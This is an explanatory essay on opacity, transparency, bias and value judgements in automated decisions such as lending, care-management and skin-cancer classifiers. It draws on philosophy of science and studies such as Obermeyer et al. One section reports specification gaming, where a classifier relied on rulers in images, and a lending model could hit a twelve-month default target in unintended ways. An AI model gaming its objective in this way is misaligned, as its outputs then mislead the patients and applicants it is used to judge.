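# Transparency and explainability in automated decisions, and which kinds help to manage bias and value judgements

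## Opacity, transparency, bias and value-laden choices defined

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or recommends one to a human who decides. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the reviewer is the human who sees the output and can accept or overrule it. Over the past decade, journalists and researchers have shown that some of these systems disadvantage people by race or sex, and the usual response is to demand that the systems be transparent or explainable. The European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be transparent. But Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue in *Transparency as Answerability* that even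 the most detailed rules leave open who should be able to see what. Much of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from philosophers of science, who spent decades debating the value judgements hidden in expert results before they turned to software.

### A lender's scoring rule

Take an invented lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 12 if the applicant lives in district D

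Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 55 and gets the loan. The same applicant with an address in D scores 43 and is refused. They would need to earn 14,000 more or owe 7,000 less to reach the threshold.

Ethnicity is not an input, but 80% of minority applicants live in D, compared with 20% of majority applicants, and the two groups are of equal size. The deduction takes an average of 9.6 points from minority applicants and 2.4 from majority applicants, and four in every five people affected are from the minority. District here is a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a measurable variable that stands in for another, whether or not anyone at the lender intended it to.

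### Opacity

Whether this rule is opaque depends on the person. Humphreys (2009) gives the standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that affect what its results justify believing. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce. For such cases he added a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits ordinary cases better than a yes-or-no classification.

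On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The analyst who wrote the lender's formula can see all of it, but a loan officer whose screen shows only "43, refuse" cannot. The formula may become less opaque to an applicant once she receives a copy. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge. An applicant may care most about whether the lender has the right figure for her debt, and a regulator about who lives in D.

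In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) applies Humphreys' notion of opacity to large language models, arguing that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output as it happens. A reader objected that he had no idea how his refrigerator worked either, which raises the worry that the notion makes everything opaque. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so whether something is opaque depends on the circumstances. That seems right but incomplete, because when a lender refuses a loan, at least two people have a claim to know how the decision was made, the officer who has to answer for it and the applicant it affects.

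Humphreys's definition leaves open why a person lacks the knowledge. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources:

- Secrecy: a company or state keeps the workings to itself. The lender might treat its formula as a trade secret.
- Lack of technical skill: the workings are available, but the person cannot read them. The lender might publish its formula only as program code.
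- The character of machine learning at scale: a learned model can combine thousands of inputs in ways that even its builders cannot follow.

The lender's four-term formula has no opacity of the last sort, but a neural network trained on the same applicants' bank records probably would have some. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching or plain language addresses lack of skill, but neither helps a builder who already has full access and training. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, another essay by Schliesser, observes that Burrell never defines opacity itself and that only the last of her sources matches what Humphreys meant by it. The two accounts fit together well enough if Humphreys's is used to define opacity and Burrell's to explain its causes.

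Greif reports a distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents in the world. Someone who knows the whole formula can see that it subtracts 12 for an address in D, but not why an address there should lower the chance of repayment. The number might reflect layoffs at one large employer, falling house prices, or a history of bad loan terms in that part of town, and the formula doesn't show which.

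### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Terms for the remedy, such as "interpretability" and "explainability", are used less consistently than "opacity". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others treat them as synonyms, often following the habits of their own discipline. Official and industry usage is no more consistent. A draft taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2021) uses "explainability" for whether people can easily understand a model's operations. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for nearly the same thing and keeps "explainability" for why a model made a particular decision. Specialists also confuse the terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) carries a post-publication correction to its account of the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's much-cited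 scheme, in which interpretability is the umbrella term for both transparency and after-the-fact explanations.

Transparency means that people give an audience relevant information it can access, understand and use. Interpretability is a property of a model that is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, notes that designers usually have to build this in from the start. Explainability is whether anyone can say why a model produced a particular output. One can read this from the terms of the lender's formula, but a complex model needs a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method computes afterwards.

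Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define post hoc explanations in terms that already cast doubt on them. They argue that if a substitute account matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the substitute, so any post hoc explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The warning is useful, but the definition is loaded, because a partial account can still be accurate about the part it covers. How accurate it is in practice has to be tested.

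A model can easily have one of these properties without the other. The lender's formula is about as interpretable as a model can be, but if the lender keeps it secret, applicants still have no transparency. A firm that publishes every weight of a large neural network is being transparent, but publishing the weights doesn't make the model interpretable to anyone.

Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a system and people in a given role, rather than a property of the system itself. A system is transparent to those people to the degree that its structure can settle the questions they legitimately need answered. Their test case was a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They argue that a candidate who asks why she was rejected is asking about the whole process, including its acceptance criteria and the competing candidates, and that a description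 of the algorithm covers only part of that. Similarly, a loan applicant may fairly ask whether the lender recorded her debt correctly, and the scoring formula cannot answer that, however clearly the lender presents it. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the person asking would understand the answer, but managing bias requires considering this too, because people cannot use information they don't understand to object to a decision.

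Some bodies define transparency even more broadly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes both the interpretability of a system and the justifiability of its design and results. It is better to keep these apart, because the lender could fully explain the 12-point deduction and still be unable to justify it.

### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians and campaigners often mean different things when they call an algorithm biased. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, start from the older, neutral sense of bias as deviation from a standard. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true average in a population, and moral bias is deviation from a moral norm. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They cite figures showing that women made up 7.8% of US aerospace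 engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages deviate from women's share of the general population, but saying that either reflects an injustice requires a moral standard and more facts about how people came to be in those jobs.

Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, takes the moral notion of bias from the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who equated "bias of moral import" with unfair discrimination: denying people a good, or giving them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Stinson's best example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but could not hire teachers fast enough for all the classes. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. Stinson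 also supervised a university exam in a hall that held only students from the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting was just as lopsided, but the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the students were not disadvantaged and the sorting was not biased in the moral sense.

The lender can be in either position, or both. If people in D repay as well as anyone else, the 12-point deduction is an error, and the minority bears most of it. If they default more often than others with the same income and debt, by exactly the margin that 12 points represents, the score is statistically unbiased as a forecast. It still marks down reliable borrowers in D for their neighbours' record, and most of those borrowers belong to the minority. Whether that wrongs them is a question about fairness, which repayment data cannot settle.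 The lender could then drop the district term on principle, accepting forecasts that are too generous for D in order to treat applicants more fairly. Danks and London defend trade-offs of this kind, arguing that a deliberate statistical bias can be the way to meet a moral standard.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* points out that in policy and activism, to call an algorithm biased is also to demand that others repair it, compensate people or stop using it. Critics of such a demand need to be able to see the standard behind it, which is a good reason to name the standard each time an algorithm is called biased.

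### Value-laden choices

Someone chose the 12, the threshold of 50 and the inclusion of district. The philosopher Rune Nyrup (2022) calls a choice contingent if someone with the same evidence, methods and resources could reasonably have chosen otherwise. A contingent choice is value-laden when the reasonable options differ in their potential effects on things people care about. Whether the lender records income in thousands or in single units is contingent but not value-laden, since it can adjust the multiplier to keep every score the same. The choice of threshold is value-laden because at 45 the lender would make more loans that borrowers fail to repay, while at 55 it would turn away more people who would have repaid. These errors harm different people, and philosophers call the risk of making them inductive risk. Facts about repayment alone don't determine which threshold to use. A model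 or formula is value-laden in a derived sense when a different choice during its development would have changed its likely effects.

Nyrup's definition does not require that anybody was thinking about values. That is deliberate, and it rests on Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, who separated four ways in which values can bear on a choice:

- As motive: a value moves the person who chooses. The lender's analyst adds the district term because she wants to protect the firm from losses.
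- As justification: a value gives a good reason for the choice, whether or not anyone acted on it. Sparing people debts they cannot repay might justify a high threshold that the lender in fact set out of caution about its own money.
- As cause: someone's holding a value influences the choice, perhaps through another person. A former director who distrusted D told staff to keep records by district, and the analyst, who has never heard of him, uses the column because it is there.
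- As what is affected: the choice promotes or damages something of value. The deduction changes who can buy a car or open a shop.

In the later chapter *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward illustrates the causal sense with an everyday example. Keira lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest. Keira's frugality influenced Randall's choice, though it wasn't one of his motives. One choice can be value-laden in several of these senses at once, and Ward does not claim to list them all.

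People misunderstand one another when they don't distinguish these senses of "value-laden". Some philosophers hold that scientists could always avoid value judgements by flipping a coin between options that the evidence leaves open. Ward shows that whether this works depends on the sense. If the lender's analyst tosses a coin between thresholds of 45 and 50 and gets 50, no value need have motivated that choice, but she also can't claim to have justified it. The threshold affects applicants exactly as it would if she had chosen it deliberately. Since Nyrup's definition concerns effects, the threshold is still value-laden under that definition, whatever her method or motives.

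### What transparency requires, and three kinds of it

If such choices cannot be avoided, people who rely on a system can at least ask to know about them. Nyrup sets three requirements. *Openness* means that the information reaches the right audience or is available to it. *Comprehensibility* means that the audience can understand and use it. Both presuppose *explicitness*, which means that whoever communicates the information is aware of it and can put it into words. The lender meets the first two by sending each refused applicant a plain letter that lists the four terms of the score. It fails on explicitness if a statistical package produced the 12 and nobody on the staff can say what it reflects. This problem is worse when a learned model satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers did not want, which computer scientists call specification gaming.

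Nyrup then divides transparency by the sort of information it conveys.

*Epistemic transparency* is information about the grounds and uncertainties of a result. The lender would publish the formula, the repayment records behind it and the margin of error on each number. If the records were thin, they might support any deduction for D between 4 and 20 points. The applicant who scored 43 could then have scored anything from 35 to 51, and a reviewer who knew this would have reason to look again before refusing. The aim, which Nyrup takes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, is for experts to explain the options and uncertainties and leave value judgements, as far as possible, to the people who rely on the result.

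Under value transparency, the experts may make those judgements themselves, as long as they tell people which values are involved. It has two forms, one forward-looking and one backward-looking.

*Retrospective value transparency* is information about the values that motivated or influenced a choice (Ward's senses of motive and cause). The lender would say that its board set the threshold at 50 because it considered a default worse than a missed customer, and that it used district data because they were cheap.

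*Prospective value transparency* is information about how relying on the system is likely to affect things people value, and about which values would justify relying on it. These are Ward's other two senses. The lender, or someone else, would state that the rule puts minority applicants 7.2 points behind majority applicants with the same incomes and debts, and that only someone who values avoiding losses more than equal access to credit has reason to accept the rule.

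The two statements can both be true and still lead a reader to opposite verdicts. A board that never thought about ethnicity can describe its motives honestly, and an applicant will find nothing to object to in that description, but the 7.2 points remain. Nyrup argues that for someone deciding whether to rely on the rule, the likely effects are often what directly matters, and the designers' motives are at most an indirect clue to them.

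## How bias and value judgements enter a decision system

An analyst could have written the lender's formula by hand, but many systems get theirs by machine learning. A developer collects records of past cases, picks the outcome the software should predict (the target variable, or label), and runs a program that adjusts the numbers in a model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The fitting is automatic, but people still decide what to predict, which information to use, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. These decisions affect who gets a loan.

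### Choosing what to predict

Problem formulation means turning a vague goal into a target that software can measure and predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, illustrate it with an employer who wants help finding "good" employees for a sales team. The employer may be thinking of personable people, but that quality is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easy to get, so the employer uses them instead and defines a good applicant as one with high predicted sales. Those figures may barely reflect the work of someone who calms angry customers or trains newcomers.

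The choice of target can also determine which groups lose out. Passi and Barocas describe three ways this happens, drawing on earlier work by Barocas and Andrew Selbst. First, the target, such as high sales, may be more common in one group. An employer can perhaps defend using that target, unless another would have served the business as well and turned away fewer people from the other group. Second, the target may be less accurate for some people than for others, as when developers use arrests to measure crime, although arrest records give a racially skewed picture of who commits it. Third, the available data may predict the target well for one group and badly for another, which then suffers more errors.

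Inaccurate targets are especially hard to detect because developers normally test a model on cases they held back from training, and those cases carry labels from the same source. A model that has learned to predict arrests will do well when tested on more arrests. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same flawed process labelled both the training and test cases, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes about crime itself.

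Their main evidence comes from the six months in 2017 that one of the pair spent as a data scientist at a large US firm. They use false names for the firm and its subsidiary, "CarCorp". CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and a manager there wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. After some argument, the staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer could finance. They planned to predict which dealer would approve which person, but few dealers shared their decisions. Credit scores seemed the next best option, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Market research and word of mouth then suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The models did little better than chance,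 and the company halted the project.

By then credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, and they show that the change of target had moral consequences. The first plan matched people to dealers by past approvals, so almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would reproduce any prejudices the dealers had. The second plan would exclude everyone with a score below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before. Someone who wants to give each borrower as many chances as possible has reason to prefer the first plan, while someone who wants to counter dealers' biases may prefer the second.

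Nobody on the team debated the matter in those terms. Their choice depended largely on the data they had and the price of getting more. In Ward's terms, the choice affected things of value, although no value judgement about fairness had motivated it. This makes it hard to learn about such choices by asking designers for their reasons.

### Spending in place of medical need

CarCorp's project harmed no one, but a health-care system that made a similar substitution was already in use across the United States when *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it. Hospitals and insurers used the software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers seldom see how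 a commercial product works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the objective and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

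Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. However, the scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

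Both findings can be true because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A person who needs care and doesn't get it costs less, so an accurate forecast of her costs understates her need. In Danks and London's terms, the score was statistically unbiased relative to spending but badly biased relative to illness.

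The study simulated a programme without the disparity. It replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so the 46.5% figure is better as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what a new model would achieve.

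For the second result, the researchers trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
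| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so a manager who wants to save money and one who wants to treat the sickest have reason to predict different things. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to reduce it, and that the whole industry did the same. But they report that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a manager who only wants to save money might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

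The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing only the prediction target, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

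### Inputs that stand in for group membership

Leaving race out of the health software did not prevent the disparity. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises fairness through unawareness, the idea that deleting a sensitive characteristic stops a model from discriminating by it. The model can still do so because other inputs can encode the characteristic indirectly.

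The troublesome proxy in the health software was the target, whereas the one in the lender's formula is an input, the district term. This term lowers minority applicants' scores by an average of 9.6 points and majority applicants' scores by an average of 2.4.

Suppose a critic notices this, and the lender deletes the district column and trains a new model on account records, which include the bank branch each applicant uses. 90% of D's residents, whatever their ethnicity, use the local branch, as do 10% of people from elsewhere. If the model deducts 12 points for using that branch, minority applicants lose 8.9 points on average and majority applicants 3.1. The gap shrinks from 7.2 points to about 5.8, so four-fifths of it remains even though the data include neither ethnicity nor address. A real lender may hold hundreds of columns, and a model can combine several that each weakly predict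 address to predict it much more accurately.

A learning program would pick the branch simply because it reduces errors on past records, which were shaped by earlier lending practices. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of withholding credit from whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. If earlier lenders offered people in D only expensive loans, more of those loans would have failed, and those failures would count against today's applicants from D.

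The lender could try to remove every input that correlates with ethnicity, but income often does, and a lender that ignored income would make many loans that people could not repay. Ferrara notes that a system's output can correlate with sex only because sex correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs are fair grounds for a decision despite the correlation. The lender can use data to measure how much each input improves the forecast, but has to judge whether the improvement justifies the burden on the minority.

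Proxies can also cancel each other out on average, which makes them easy to miss. The lender could keep the district term and add 12 points for members of a credit union to which 80% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants belong. The average combined effect of the two terms would then be zero for both groups, but a minority applicant who lives in D and doesn't belong to the credit union would still lose 12 points. Ferrara treats this as a failure of equal treatment even when overall outcomes are equal.

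### Deciding which mistakes are worse

A model with a sensible target and defensible inputs will still make mistakes, and somebody has to decide how many of each kind to accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner described a similar problem in science in 1953. He argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later called the danger of such a mistake "inductive risk". In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, because scientists also risk error when they choose a method or interpret their data.

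*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) explains Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. Values play a direct role, which Douglas rules out, when an analyst concludes that an applicant will repay because that would be a happy outcome. They play an indirect role when the analyst asks for stronger evidence before refusing an applicant because a wrongful refusal does great harm. Douglas considers this indirect role legitimate and unavoidable.

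For a lender, one can put the indirect role into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will default. A bad loan has a cost of C_default, refusing someone who would have repaid has a cost of C_refusal, and correct decisions cost nothing. The lender doesn't know what this applicant will do, so it compares expected costs:

expected cost of approving = *p* × C_default

expected cost of refusing = (1 − *p*) × C_refusal

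Refusing is the better choice when approving has the higher expected cost:

*p* × C_default > (1 − *p*) × C_refusal

Adding *p* × C_refusal to both sides gives *p* × (C_refusal + C_default) > C_refusal. The lender should therefore refuse when

*p* > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_default)

If one lender sets the cost of a wrongful refusal at 1 and the cost of a bad loan at 4, its threshold for refusal is a 1/5, or 20%, chance of default. If another lender sets both costs at 4, its threshold is 4/8, or 50%. The first lender would refuse an applicant with a 30% chance of default and the second would give her a loan, even if they agreed completely about her chances.

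The formula can also be used to work out the ratio implied by an existing threshold. If applicants who score exactly 50 under the lender's rule default one time in five, a threshold of 50 treats a bad loan as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, whether or not anyone at the lender considered that ratio.

The costs assigned to wrong decisions depend partly on whose losses count. A lender's accounts may show that it loses four times as much on a typical default as it earns from a typical good borrower, but this gives a ratio of 4 to 1 only if the lender's money is all that matters. An applicant who would have repaid may lose a job because she could not buy the car she needed to get to work, and counting her loss could raise C_refusal from 1 to 4. A bad loan can also ruin the borrower, which is a reason to raise C_default. Researchers can estimate how often these things happen and how much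 harm they do, but how much a borrower's loss should count against a lender's is a moral judgement that cannot be settled from repayment records.

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) shows that value judgements can enter before anyone sets a threshold. In its example, a bank trains a classifier to sort applicants into low-risk and high-risk customers. Training adjusts the weights on income, savings and other factors to minimise the total cost of errors, and a developer has to specify the cost of each kind of error. A bank that puts financial security first will set a high cost for bad loans, and one that prefers to take risks will set a high cost for lost customers, so the two banks will get different models from the same records.

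A developer who keeps the default error weights is still choosing how much each kind of error matters. Standard training counts all errors equally, which in the lender's case means treating a bad loan as no worse than a lost customer. In Karaca's medical example, most people tested for a cancer don't have it, so a model that classifies everyone as healthy can be highly accurate without finding a single case. If 1 person in 100 has the disease, such a model is right 99% of the time. Developers of cancer classifiers therefore give a missed case much more weight than a false alarm, out of concern for patients' safety.

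Another philosopher, Justin Biddle, makes a similar argument about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The people who build them have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and some of these trade-offs affect some groups of defendants very differently from others.

Karaca wants the costs to reflect how much risk a model's intended users can bear. This is odd for a loan, because the user is the bank and the person harmed by a wrongful refusal is the applicant. A developer who followed this advice could build a model that suited the bank but gave no weight to the harm to applicants. This problem doesn't refute the argument that developers have to make a value judgement, but that argument doesn't establish whose values they should use.

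Richard Jeffrey raised the best-known objection to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inject a child and a vet about to inject a monkey face different stakes, and a scientist who declares the vaccine safe has to favour one of them. If the scientist gives both the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can weigh the risk separately.

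Applied to lending, Jeffrey's advice would be to build software that reports a probability of default, such as 30%, and leaves the decision to the bank. This is a good idea where the costs vary from case to case, and it is often possible, although Karaca's classifier outputs only an acceptance or a rejection. The strongest reply to Jeffrey is that values may have affected the probability itself. Karaca quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who observes that assigning a probability already depends on accepting certain data and background assumptions, any of which could be wrong. In the lender's case, someone had to decide whether a borrower who paid three months late counts as a default, and the 30% depends on that decision. Even if the developer leaves the question of costs to the bank, the bank still has to answer it to decide on any application.

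Karaca does agree with Jeffrey on one point. Counting how many of a model's predictions match the labels in a test set requires no social values, but deciding whether the match is good enough for lending or medicine does. This usefully limits the argument, because people with opposed politics can still agree on an error rate. Their agreement is less reassuring if the labels are arrests, which can reflect policing decisions as well as crime.

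People who rely on a system may never have made the value judgements built into it. Magnus discusses a student who treats results as significant below the conventional cut-off of 0.05 because a teacher said to, without knowing that the cut-off trades one kind of error against another. That trade-off reflects the values of the scientific community, or of statisticians long ago, a persistence that the philosopher Per Wikman-Svahn calls "value inertia". Opaque software can be worse, because its risks need not reflect the values of the customer, the engineer or the company. Magnus imagines an engineer who cuts corners to meet a deadline and a marketing department that assures customers the product is unbiased. A loan officer who applies a threshold of 50 could be in the same position as either the student or the customer.

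### Solutions that nobody intended

A developer can choose the target, the inputs and the penalties for errors with care and still end up with a model that nobody would have approved. In 2017 Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford, told The Daily Beast about a classifier that he and a group of computer scientists had trained on 129,000 images of skin lesions. It identified cancer as well as board-certified dermatologists did. But dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a lesion only when it worries them, so images with rulers were more likely to show cancer, and the classifier became more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

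This is specification gaming. The system's formal objective was to match the diagnoses attached to the images, and relying on rulers helped it do so. The designers wanted it to assess the lesion, but the objective equally rewarded detecting signs that a doctor was already worried. The shortcut could cause false alarms in a clinic that measures every mole, and missed cancers wherever people photograph their skin without a ruler.

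Designers may not know that such a solution exists. To rule it out in advance, they would have to think of it, and a photograph contains countless details that have nothing to do with disease. Reading the finished model doesn't help much either, because it consists of a great many numbers set by the training program, with no line of code about rulers. Ordinary testing also fails if the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, since the rulers are just as informative there. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, makes the general point that shortcuts don't show up when the test data resemble the training data, and appear only as gaps in performance across skin tones, devices and clinics.

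A particular shortcut is fairly easy to test for once someone suspects it. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues on coloured patches in skin images. The classifier they trained relied partly on the patches when it judged a lesion benign. Because the researchers already had the patches in mind, they knew to insert them into images of malignant lesions, and misdiagnoses rose significantly when they did.

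A ruler is obviously irrelevant once somebody notices it, but other unintended solutions are harder to classify. Suppose the lender trains a model to minimise defaults within twelve months, because its records go back no further. The model may come to favour applicants who have enough savings to keep up payments for a year but too little income to continue after that. The lender's twelve-month default rate would fall while more of its customers ended up with debts they could not clear. One could call this a malfunction, or say that the model met the lender's goal on an interpretation that ranks early repayment above borrowers' long-term security. Although nobody at the lender chose that ranking, its effects are as value-laden as if someone had.

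The problem with rulers has persisted despite publicity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined a network for detecting melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, by matching the network's internal components to recognisable concepts. Some components responded to signs dermatologists also use, such as irregular streaks or a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to measurement scale bars, blue plasters and reddened skin. The network used plasters and reddened skin as strong evidence for the category "other", and scale bars somewhat more as evidence for melanoma.

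Widely used data still contains a correlation that could teach a model the same shortcut. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that in a public collection of 25,331 skin images from 2019, the presence of a ruler correlates with melanoma at 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is weak and doesn't prove that any given model relies on it, but any model trained on those images could learn it.

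*CAMEO* describes another shortcut that connects specification gaming with bias. The healthy skin around a lesion carries no diagnostic information, but if photographs of one diagnosis come more often from people with lighter skin, a model can use skin tone as evidence for that diagnosis. The patient's complexion then affects the result, even though the designers gave the model no column for race and asked it only to recognise disease.

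## Whether learning algorithms carry values even in principle

Skewed records and commercial priorities explain many of the problems described so far, but removing them would not be enough to eliminate value judgements, according to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, she argues that even a superhuman engineer with good data and no interest in money or career could not build a value-free learning algorithm for use on real people. She sets aside biased data and the undisputed influence of social values on which problems firms work on, and considers only the inference from past cases to a general rule. If values are part of that inference, nobody can remove them, and the most anyone can do is make them explicit.

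### Why data never settle the rule

Suppose every past borrower with a debt below 10 repaid, every borrower with a debt above 20 defaulted, and nobody had a debt in between. A rule of refusing people who owe more than 12 fits these records perfectly, and so does a rule of refusing people who owe more than 18. The two rules give different answers for an applicant who owes 15, and nothing in the records determines which is right. More records might settle this case, but any finite set of records fits more than one general rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Johnson traces it to David Hume, who saw that past cases can't logically guarantee what future ones will be like.

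Hume answered that people instinctively assume nature is uniform. That assumption doesn't help much here, because the future can resemble the past in many ways, and both cut-offs treat new borrowers as being like old ones. A learner needs more specific assumptions, which Johnson calls canons of inference.

Defenders of value-free science can accept all of this. In 1977 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers came to call these epistemic values, because they are supposed to lead to the truth. On this view, an engineer who picks the simplest rule that fits the records has made an assumption but hasn't taken sides on any social question.

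### Two ways to blur the line

Johnson's reply draws on two arguments in the work of Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science who argued in the 1990s that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones.

The *justification argument* concerns the reasons for preferring one epistemic virtue to another. Kuhn lists consistency with accepted theories as a virtue, and Longino contrasts it with novelty, which favours theories that depart from accepted ones. Feminists have a social reason to want novelty, since older theories helped to sustain the oppression of women. Preferring consistency in that setting protects the status quo, so either choice rests on social values. Similarly, an engineer may have to choose between a simple model with a fixed form and a flexible one that can follow irregular patterns. To justify preferring the simple one, she will probably have to explain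 what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social matters. If she appeals to another epistemic virtue instead, someone can ask her to justify that one too.

The *constitutive argument* is that a virtue can itself embody social values in a particular setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on sleeping drugs and driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the researchers followed the virtue of simplicity, which means assuming as few kinds of things as possible. They assumed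 a single kind of body, which was male because their society treated men as the standard case.

The trials do seem to have been bad science, since the recommended dose was wrong for women and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have wanted to know that. But this objection doesn't fully answer Johnson, because somebody has to decide for whom to check accuracy. A dose can look good on average while being wrong for half the population.

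In machine learning, Johnson applies the constitutive argument to the loss function, the formula that scores how bad each error is during training. A good loss function should reflect how serious mistakes really are, which depends on what matters to people. She also relies on inductive risk. Jeffrey advises reporting only probabilities, but Johnson replies that most programs go on to classify people, and that the arguments about virtues still apply to the methods that produce the probabilities.

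### The no-free-lunch theorem

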